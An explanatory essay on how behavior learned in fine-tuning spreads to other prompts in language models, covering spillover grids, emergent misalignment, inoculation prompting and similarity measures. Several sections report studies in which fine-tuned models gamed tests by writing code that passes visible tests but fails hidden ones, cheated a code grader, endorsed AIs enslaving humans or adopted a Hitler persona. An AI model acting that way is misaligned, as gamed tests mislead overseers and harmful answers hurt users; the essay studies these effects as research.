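# Which notion of similarity predicts how fine-tuned behavior spreads between contexts in language models

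## Fine-tuning in one context and change in others

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to teach a skill, a tone or a rule, and the training examples often share a fixed piece of text, such as an instruction to act as a math tutor. The model frequently shows the behavior it learned with that text when it is given other text. Researchers would like to predict when this will happen, and most of their proposals use some notion of similarity between the text used in training and the text used later.

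OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its written instruction described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

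The cause was reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had designed one signal to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The signal applied only under the Nerdy instruction, but as creature words became more frequent there, they also became more frequent without the instruction, by nearly the same relative proportion.

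Equal relative changes can differ greatly in absolute size. Suppose goblins now appear in 10% of Nerdy answers, up from 1%, and in 0.1% of ordinary ones, up from 0.01%. Both rates have grown tenfold, but hardly anyone would notice the change in the ordinary answers.

Some of the later spread may also have come from model outputs being reused as training examples, a feedback loop that OpenAI describes. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Once a tic is in the general training examples, a model can learn it from them directly, without generalizing from one instruction to another. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

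Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a cleaner experiment with no feedback loop. They generated answers containing the word "goblin" to a wide range of user requests, fine-tuned two small open models once on those answers under a single instruction, and measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other instructions. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that instruction and in 50.5%, on average, under the others. So the behavior can spread without a feedback loop, at least when a model learns from example answers, which is not quite what OpenAI did.

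### Prompts, personas and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, either by making example answers more likely (supervised fine-tuning) or by using rewards. Because the model uses the same weights in every conversation, fine-tuning in one context can change its behavior in others.

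A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding app, that told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. "Context" is a broader term for any text that frames a request, including a system prompt, a persona instruction or a subject domain.

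A persona is a consistent pattern of behavior that a model shows in a context and that fits a short description, such as "playful mentor". The default persona is the helpful assistant that a chat model presents when no system prompt specifies another.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes a revised list to the next layer. The list, or vector, at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Researchers can compare two contexts by their hidden states as well as by their wording. To get one vector per context, Zhao and colleagues placed each system prompt before 10,000 web texts, recorded the hidden state at the last input token, and averaged the results. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one web text and keeps what all the inputs share, including the system prompt.

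### Measuring spillover on a grid

Spillover is the change that fine-tuning in one context causes in a model's behavior in other contexts. Clarke (2025), in *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, uses the word in nearly this sense, for the effect of training in one context on a model's predictions in a wide range of others. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, make it a formula. If f₀ is the model before fine-tuning and f₁ the model after it, the spillover on a set of inputs x is

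½ · E‖f₁(x) − f₀(x)‖²,

or half the average squared change in output. That quantity counts every change, wanted or not and in whatever direction. Someone worried about goblins wants the rate of one particular behavior.

The usual tool for that is a training–evaluation grid. Each row is a source context, in which the researcher trains one copy of the model. Each column is a target context, in which the researcher then tests that copy. The cells hold the measured rate of the trained behavior. Here is an invented grid with three contexts, in percent of answers that mention a goblin:

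| Source context | Tested as nerdy mentor | Tested as helpful assistant | Tested as legal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy mentor | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Helpful assistant | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Legal adviser | 10 | 40 | 75 |

Write B(t; s) for the rate in target t after training in source s. The narrowness of a source, in the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, is its rate at home minus its average rate elsewhere:

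Δ(s) = B(s; s) − mean of B(t; s) over all t other than s.

Narrowness is 80 − (30 + 10)/2 = 60 points for the nerdy mentor, 70 − (60 + 50)/2 = 15 for the helpful assistant, and 75 − (10 + 40)/2 = 50 for the legal adviser. A behavior trained under the nerdy prompt mostly stays under that prompt, while one trained under the helpful-assistant prompt spreads widely to the others. Narrowness can also be negative. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant" to reward hack by writing code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The model did this 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under the others, a narrowness of −0.5 points.

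Narrowness can be misleading. If the model barely learned the behavior, with a rate of 20% in the source context and 5% elsewhere, narrowness is also 15, even though little has spread. The rates also include behavior that was present before fine-tuning. Untrained Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests by default but accepted 76.1% under a system prompt telling it to, so the column for that prompt would seem to show a lot of spillover even before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues therefore exclude prompts that explicitly request the behavior from the average. For the remaining columns, one extra row with the untrained model's rates is enough to calculate how much fine-tuning changed each rate.

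### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in spillover comes from emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful or faulty data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Similar misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for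 instance for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content.

How much fine-tuned behavior spreads depends heavily on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, then tested them on subjects outside the training data for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. Their score is the increase in misbehavior after fine-tuning as a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, and Ministral also lost 6.67 points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers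 may be plain errors. But the other six models still range from 0.079 to 0.306 on the same data. A similarity measure computed from the prompts alone would not predict that variation, since the prompts are the same for every model.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned behavior spreads through personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in hidden-state space that exist before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment.

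### Inoculation prompting

If the source context affects how far a behavior spreads, a developer can choose a context that limits the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting an unwanted behavior in the training prompt, so that it appears less when the prompt is absent. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When the prompt was removed, the model answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. A prompt calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" likewise reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The researchers suggest that the prompt makes the behavior unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change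 its behavior in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that bring out the behavior more strongly before fine-tuning tend to inoculate better, which gives a rule of thumb for choosing one. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The fifth was uninformative because none of the prompts brought out the behavior before fine-tuning.

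Inoculation prompting does not fully contain the unwanted behavior, which can return under prompts that contain no request for it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) relates this return to closeness in hidden states. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced it with clean examples, 5% of the data, that showed the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. They gave these examples a variety of prompts that did not request the unwanted behavior, repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run, and inoculated the rest. In all six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted behavior appeared less under unrelated prompts than it did with plain inoculation. Repeating the clean examples just as often under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the variety of contexts accounted for part of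 the improvement.

Inoculation seems to work less well when a model is trained with rewards than when it is trained on examples. Zhao and colleagues tested it in reinforcement learning, where the model could cheat the program that graded its code. Across four test prompts, the model cheated 23% to 45% of the time with inoculation and 42% to 55% without it.

### What a similarity measure might predict

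"Does similarity predict spillover?" runs together three questions, and the invented grid keeps them apart.

Narrowness measures how far a behavior spreads from its source, with one number per row. A measure that predicts narrowness only has to rank the sources.

The cells within a row show which targets receive the behavior. If the 30 and the 10 in the nerdy row were swapped, its narrowness would still be 60, but the behavior would go mainly to the legal adviser. This difference matters in practice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. An average over many unrelated contexts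 would have hidden this almost completely.

Fine-tuned behavior can spread more in one direction between two contexts than in the other, which appears in the grid as a difference between a cell and its mirror image across the diagonal. Spread from the nerdy mentor to the helpful assistant is 30%, while spread in the opposite direction is 60%, even though the helpful-assistant model learned the behavior slightly less well in its own context. Between the nerdy mentor and the legal adviser, spread is 10% in both directions. A similarity measure that gives each pair a single number regardless of order must predict equal spread in both directions for every pair, unless the prediction also uses something else about the source or target.

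Five accounts of similarity are candidates for answering some or all of this:

- Cosine similarity treats each context as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is the same in both directions.
- The contrast model of the psychologist Amos Tversky adds up the features that two contexts share and subtracts the features that only one of them has, with a separate weight for each side.
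- Directed measures give the path from A to B its own number, or give each context a source effect (how strongly it sends behavior to all others) and a target effect (how readily it takes behavior from them).
- Typicality is closeness to a category's central member, or prototype, a role that the default persona might play among personas, as in the comparison of 120 fine-tuned models by Zhao and colleagues.
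- Gradient overlap, the quantity behind the theory of Awasthi and colleagues, compares the directions in which two inputs would move the model's weights, and its basic form is an inner product called the tangent kernel.

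## Cosine similarity between prompts and between hidden states

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

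Suppose we describe each context with two numbers, playfulness and formality. Let the nerdy mentor be (4, 3), the helpful assistant (3, 4) and the legal adviser (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the inner product divided by 25. The cosine is 0.96 for the mentor and the assistant, 0.80 for the assistant and the adviser, and 0.60 for the mentor and the adviser.

In the invented grid above, these numbers correctly predict the order within every row. For example, they predict that a behavior trained under the mentor prompt will spread more to the assistant than to the adviser, and the rates are 30% to the assistant and 10% to the adviser. The predictions are less accurate between rows. The mentor and the assistant are the closest pair, but the rate from mentor to assistant is 30%, lower than the 50% rate from assistant to adviser.

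### Shepard's law of generalization

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard gave a precise form to the expectation that learning spreads to whatever is nearby. He proposed a universal law of generalization, in which the tendency to extend a property from one item to another falls, usually exponentially, with the distance between them in a "psychological space". In the simplest version, generalization at distance d is e^(−d), which is 37% at distance 1, 14% at distance 2 and 5% at distance 3. Shepard reasoned that a learner who finds a property in one item doesn't know how far it extends. The property covers some region around the item, and fewer of the possible regions reach a distant item than a close one.

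Nobody can observe a psychological space directly, so Shepard reconstructed it from behavior with multidimensional scaling. This method takes how similar people judge each pair of items to be (or how often they confuse them) and places the items as points, with similar pairs close together. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme, and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. Across 605,019 judgments, an exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. The two kinds of rating correlated less well with each other, at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits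 and 0.36 for vegetables, so even among people, judged similarity can be a fairly weak guide to generalization.

The enzyme question has a direction, and people might answer it differently if the two pictures swapped places. Shepard's formula removes that difference. If p(i→j) is the rate of generalization from item i to item j, the similarity is

s(i, j) = √[ p(i→j) · p(j→i) / ( p(i→i) · p(j→j) ) ].

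Applying this to the invented grid gives a similarity of 0.57 for the mentor and the assistant, although the rates in the two directions were 30% and 60%. The similarity is 0.62 for the assistant and the adviser, and 0.13 for the mentor and the adviser. Using s = e^(−d), these correspond to distances of 0.57, 0.48 and 2.05. No three points can be these distances apart, because the path from the mentor to the adviser through the assistant would be about half as long as the direct path.

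*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that for vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is exactly 2(1 − cos), so ranking contexts by cosine is the same as ranking them by distance. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, so a context can be very close to all the others only if the others are fairly close to each other. For example, if the helpful assistant has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two other contexts, those two must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other.

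Shepard's law may not need points in a space. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, derive it from information distance, roughly the length of the shortest program that converts each item into the other. They suggest testing it on complex visual or linguistic material, which seems unlikely to fit naturally into such a space, and prompts are material of this kind. Shepard's points also come from people's responses, so they agree with behavior partly by construction. A language model's vectors come from training it to predict text, so whether they also describe how it generalizes has to be tested.

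### Text embeddings and cues in the prompt

A researcher can get a vector for a prompt in two ways. One is to pass the prompt through an outside encoder, a separate model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, called text embeddings. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the fine-tuned model, but the similarity between two prompts is then the same regardless of which model is fine-tuned or how training changes it.

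The other option is to compare the model's own hidden states. A model with 28 layers produces 28 vectors at every token, so this requires choosing a token position and a layer. The last token of the prompt is a common choice of position because the model has by then processed the system prompt and the question but has not yet produced any of its answer. The layer is harder to choose, since early layers mainly reflect the prompt's wording and the last ones mainly reflect the next word the model will produce.

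The choice between prompt text and hidden states matters because odd cues can bring a behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for models that seem aligned in ordinary tests but misbehave when the prompt contains cues from the training data. The cue was a subject in their fish-recipe experiment and a format in another experiment, where they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When they added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, misalignment on the same questions rose to 25.0% and 43.3%, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

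Further training on harmless data did not fully remove the effect. After 10,000 harmless examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4.1 trained on openly requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, although this kind of training had seemed safe in the original work on emergent misalignment. GPT-4o hardly ever gave such answers under the same conditions.

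Text similarity has the most trouble explaining a result on inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with a distinctive formatting instruction, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested with both that prompt and the formatting instruction, the fine-tuned models nearly always gave their name as Hitler. With the formatting instruction alone, most rarely or never did. But they also gave that name at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which is the opposite of the training prompt.

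An encoder might place the opposite instruction close to the original because the two share a topic and several words, so text similarity can get this case right, though partly by accident. It cannot explain the variation between training runs, because any measure computed from the prompts alone gives every run the same score. Under the "be funny" prompt, among models that differed only in their random seed, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person of the twentieth century, had a much narrower effect, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to it.

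### Hidden states after inoculation

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, compares the two kinds of similarity directly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on five harmful datasets: bad medical, legal and security advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Every training example included the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They tested each model under 18 system prompts, including an empty one, "You give bad advice", "You write secure code" and a lawyer persona, with 50 answers to each of eight questions. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time under the empty prompt and 48.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt.

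The second behavior was writing in capital letters. The training examples were all-caps math answers in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and the inoculation prompt was "You always capitalize your responses". Of the 20 test prompts, a dozen suggested public announcements, for example by asking for the style of a royal herald or a town crier, and several asked for lowercase or normal text.

For each test prompt t, Kwon and colleagues recorded the hidden state h(q, t) at the last prompt token for a separate set of questions q. Their main predictor was

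a(t) = average over q of cos( h(q, t), μ ),

where μ is the mean hidden state over the inoculated training examples. A variant, which compared h(q, t) with the state for the same question under the inoculation prompt, gave a similar pattern. For the text baseline they took the cosine between each test prompt and the inoculation prompt in the embeddings of an encoder called BGE-large. The scores below are rank correlations with the rate of the behavior, averaged over datasets. A rank correlation is 1 when the predictor puts the prompts in exactly the right order, about 0 when the two orders are unrelated and negative when they tend to be reversed.

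| Behavior and model | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Hidden states predict better than text embeddings in every row. The comparison on capitals probably favors them more than a random set of prompts would. "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the inoculation prompt in subject but tells the model not to use capitals, while the prompts about heralds and town criers share little wording with the inoculation prompt but still hint at capitals. Prompts like these make wording a poor guide to effect almost by design. The misalignment results are a fairer test, and text embeddings have some predictive power there.

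The hidden-state scores came from models that had already been fine-tuned, so nobody could have used them to forecast spillover before training. They may also partly measure the behavior itself, because the hidden state in the final layers at the last token of the prompt largely determines the first word of the response. The layers used for capitals were 27 and 47, close to the output, so a high cosine there might mean little more than that the model is about to start writing in capitals. This worry is weaker for misalignment, where the layers were 16 and 32.

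Kwon and colleagues chose those layers because they had the highest rank correlations with the behavior. This gave hidden states an advantage, since text embeddings had no comparable setting to tune. According to a caption, the layer search used held-out prompts, which would limit the advantage, but the appendix lists only one set of prompts for each behavior. Either way, someone with a new model would have to measure the behavior under several prompts before knowing which layer to use.

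The evidence is also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not move a hidden state toward the inoculated one and check whether the behavior returned. Theyompared test prompts for one source context at a time, so the results concern the order of the cells within a row of the grid, and can't be used to determine which sources' behavior spreads most.

### Predictions from before training

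Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that a cosine similarity computed on the model before fine-tuning predicted the later change very well. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to name a particular rare animal, such as a quoll or a warbler, as their favorite. Then they measured how much more likely the first token of the animal's name became in 29 contexts outside the training data. As a control, they used models fine-tuned on the same sentence templates with random common animals.

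Their predictor uses the feed-forward block, a part of each layer that ends by multiplying a vector of neuron activations k by a weight matrix W. It is the cosine between k at the end of a new context and k at the end of the training phrase "favourite animal is the", averaged over the last five layers. Its rank correlation with the measured change was 0.92 in one model and 0.94 in the other. For single animals, the correlation ranged from 0.83 to 0.93.

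There is a simple reason for this to work. Suppose that training on activations k* adds a small matrix η v k*ᵀ to W, where v is the direction in the output that favors the animal's name and η is the size of the step. In another context, with activations k, the output then changes by

η v (k* · k).

The name gets a push in every context, in proportion to how much the activations there overlap with those in training. (The tangent kernel extends this reasoning to all the weights of a model.)

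The log-probability of the animal's name rose by 9.6 nats in the trained phrase, by 9.0 when the context was about a feared animal, by about 4.9 inside lists of numbers and by 2.7 after "The capital of France is". Each nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, so even the smallest rise made the name about fifteen times as likely, though a word with a one-in-a-million chance would still almost never appear. Models trained to like, dislike or merely mention an animal in answer to the same question raised the probability of its name almost equally in liking and disliking contexts. Resemblance to the training phrase mattered far more than attitude, which may also be why opposite instructions can trigger an inoculated behavior.

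It is unclear whether the result carries over to personas. The fine-tuning here mostly pushed the model toward one word fragment, whereas a system prompt about loving the animal brought in a richer concept, including the animal's size and speed. Kim and Choi also averaged over the five layers where they found that fine-tuning makes the change, so the choice of layers depended on the trained models even though the cosines did not.

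Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a looser link between earlier similarity and later generalization. Park trained small models on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them. Park then used one task to fine-tune the models on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and tested whether they could use the new cities in the other tasks. Fine-tuning on the angle task helped on all the others, but fine-tuning on the distance task helped on none.

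Park measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when cities that are close together in one model's hidden states are also close together in another's. The CKA between two models, each trained from scratch on a single task, partly predicted how well new cities carried over between those tasks in a third model trained on all seven. Park calls this puzzling because the third model had learned the tasks together. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, a conference abstract on the same kind of experiment, suggests why the prediction is only partial. Some tasks seem to put the new cities in a subspace separate from the model's existing map, which a similarity score computed before fine-tuning would not detect.

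Distance in meaning is also an inconsistent predictor. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The ideological shift faded as the questions moved further in meaning from the training topics, much as Shepard's law would suggest, but it still affected a task measuring gender bias. Fine-tuning on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers only to directly related questions, not to tangential ones. So how quickly an effect fades depends on what the model learns as well as on the distance.

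In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), Krishna, Naik and colleagues found that similarity between datasets often failed to predict transfer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for judging whether one follows from the other, was very similar to a set of grade-school math problems by their measures of style and meaning. But training on MNLI changed math accuracy only from 9.78% to 9.33%, while training on Flipkart product reviews, which were very different in style from the math problems, raised it to 14.59%. Training on Amazon reviews even cut accuracy on Flipkart reviews from 63.55% to 39.95%, though much of that drop may be because Amazon's labels were one to five stars and Flipkart's were positive, neutral and negative.

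Krishna and colleagues attribute many of the surprises to properties such as answer length and label balance. Accuracy is harder to predict than the rate of a verbal habit, because it can fall when the model picks up the wrong answer format or stops too early. But the results show that an encoder's similarity scores can miss much of what affects accuracy after fine-tuning.

### A few dominant directions

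Hidden states often share a large component, which can make their cosine similarity high even when they otherwise differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, mostly because they share a first coordinate of 10. Subtracting that shared component leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between real models' hidden states into each dimension's contribution and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated it. Kim and Choi had a related problem when they compared how different trait prompts changed the hidden state. The raw changes for two traits had cosines of 0.56 to 0.96 because most of each change was common to all traits. Kim and Choi had to subtract one trait's change from another's to see what was specific to a trait.

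*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, using tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation by an average of only 0.001 on encoders whose variance was spread evenly over many directions, but by 0.055 on those where a few directions dominated. A measure that compares the rank order of the numbers in each vector, which prevents any single large number from dominating the result, achieved most of the larger gain. Removing the dominant directions largely restored cosine's performance and nearly eliminated the advantage of the alternatives.

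BGE-large was one of the encoders with evenly spread embeddings, while Qwen2.5-7B had a few dominant directions and gained 0.067 from a measure other than cosine. If the hidden states that Kwon and colleagues used also have a few dominant directions, then cosine suited their text embeddings better than their hidden states, yet the hidden states still did better. A measure better suited to the hidden states might widen the gap.

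However, removing the common component can be a mistake. In Kim and Choi's fine-tuned models, 91% to 99% of the boost to the animal's name came from neuron activity that was the same at every position. This shared activity carried the name into every context. Subtracting it might make the ranking of contexts clearer but hide how much of the behavior spreads to all of them.

### Arbitrary scales

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a different objection, that the cosine between two learned vectors can change while the model's predictions stay the same. They studied a model common in recommender systems, which gives each user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from their inner product. Suppose a user is (2, 1) and two items are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between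 the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of both items by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 gives a user of (2/3, 1) and items of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8.

Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions, so the cosine depends on which one training reaches. Steck and colleagues show that one permitted rescaling can make the cosine between any two different items zero. A second common objective fixes the scale and gives unique cosines, though not necessarily good ones. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one.

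Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from training, not from cosine similarity. Keeping vectors at length 1 during training, as is done for many text encoders, removes the freedom to rescale. Normalizing them afterwards does not help, because the angles are already distorted. This argument supports using cosine similarity on text embeddings more than on hidden states, and Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for deep networks trained without such a constraint. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that an invertible linear change of coordinates keeps all the information in a representation but can still change its cosines.

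The objection is weaker for spillover, because rescaling leaves a model's current predictions unchanged but changes what it learns next. In the example, suppose a gradient step raises the first item's prediction by adjusting only the user's vector, which moves it along that item's vector. In the original coordinates, the two items are at right angles, so the second item's prediction doesn't change. In the rescaled coordinates, where their cosine is 0.8, the second item's prediction rises by 0.8 times as much as the first's. The scale can therefore help predict the effects of further training, even though it is arbitrary for describing what the model does now.

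### One number for both directions

In the invented grid, the rates between the mentor and the assistant are 30% in one direction and 60% in the other. A prediction based on cosine alone can do no better than 45% for both, which is wrong by 15 points each time. Real transfer can be more lopsided. Krishna and colleagues found that training on code raised math accuracy by 9.40 points, while training on math lowered code accuracy by 1.05 points.

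The hidden-state measure of Kwon and colleagues could partly capture differences between the two directions of spread, because it uses the model after fine-tuning in the source context. Training under the mentor prompt and training under the assistant prompt produce two different models, and the cosine between the two contexts may differ between them. This measure requires a training run for every row of the grid. Text embeddings and the predictor of Kim and Choi don't require those runs, but they give each pair of contexts a single value, so predicting a difference between the two directions requires another variable, such as how far each context lies from the default persona.

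## Shared and distinctive features

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that similarity has a direction, at least as people judge it. He criticized each of the three rules that every distance must obey.

Minimality puts every item at distance zero from itself, so nothing can be more similar to an item than the item itself. But in some recognition experiments, people mistake an item for a different one more often than they identify it correctly. Symmetry fails in ordinary speech, where people say that a son resembles his father or that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely the reverse. Under the triangle inequality, the direct path between two items cannot be longer than a detour through a third. Tversky gave a counterexample based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but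 Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

Training–evaluation grids can break the same rules. The reward-hacking rates that Zhao and colleagues measured break minimality because the average rate was slightly higher under other prompts than under the training prompt. The invented grid breaks the other two rules.

### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative was to describe each item as a set of features instead of a point in a space. For spillover, let x be the source context and y the target context, with feature sets X and Y. The contrast model gives the similarity of the target to the source as

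S(y, x) = θ f(Y∩X) − α f(Y−X) − β f(X−Y).

Here Y∩X contains the features that both contexts have, Y−X those that only the target has, and X−Y those that only the source has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and in the simplest version it counts them. The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive.

Tversky derived this formula from three assumptions about the order of similarities and two technical conditions. The first assumption is that similarity depends only on the three sets. The second is that similarity rises when two items gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one. For example, the block letter E is more like F than like I because E and F share more lines. The third, independence, is that the combined effect of any two of the sets ranks pairs in the same order whatever the third set is.

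Counts of shared and distinctive features predict people's similarity ratings fairly well for everyday objects. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and a sled, and had 40 others list each vehicle's features. Across pairs of vehicles, rated similarity correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of distinctive features.

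The weights people give to shared and distinctive features depend on the task. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati showed students two pairs of countries, West and East Germany and Ceylon and Nepal. In one group, 66.7% chose the Germanys as the more similar pair. In another, 70% chose them as the more different pair. The students knew more about the Germanys, so that pair had more shared features and more distinctive ones. Tversky and Gati concluded that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. If the weights can change between two questions about the same countries, there is little reason to expect weights measured on people to carry over to fine-tuning.

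The contrast model also allows similarity to have a direction. In "a toy train is like a real train", the toy train is the subject and the real train is the referent. Tversky proposed that people focus on the subject, so its distinctive features count for more, which means α > β. A toy train then comes out as quite similar to a real one, since the real train has most of its features, while the real train has many features that the toy lacks. If f is additive, the two directions differ by

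S(y, x) − S(x, y) = (α − β)(f(X) − f(Y)),

so all the asymmetry comes from a single number for each context, its total prominence.

### Countries, letters and language models

Tversky and Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries in which one country was clearly more prominent, such as the United States and Mexico. Given both phrasings, 66 of 69 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of the same pairs from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. The average rating was 6.46 for the similarity of the United States to Mexico and about 7.6 for the similarity of Mexico to the United States.

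Across all pairs, ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) but small on a 20-point scale, and a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, went the other way. So people's similarity judgments are asymmetric, but far less so than a grid with 30% in one direction and 60% in the other.

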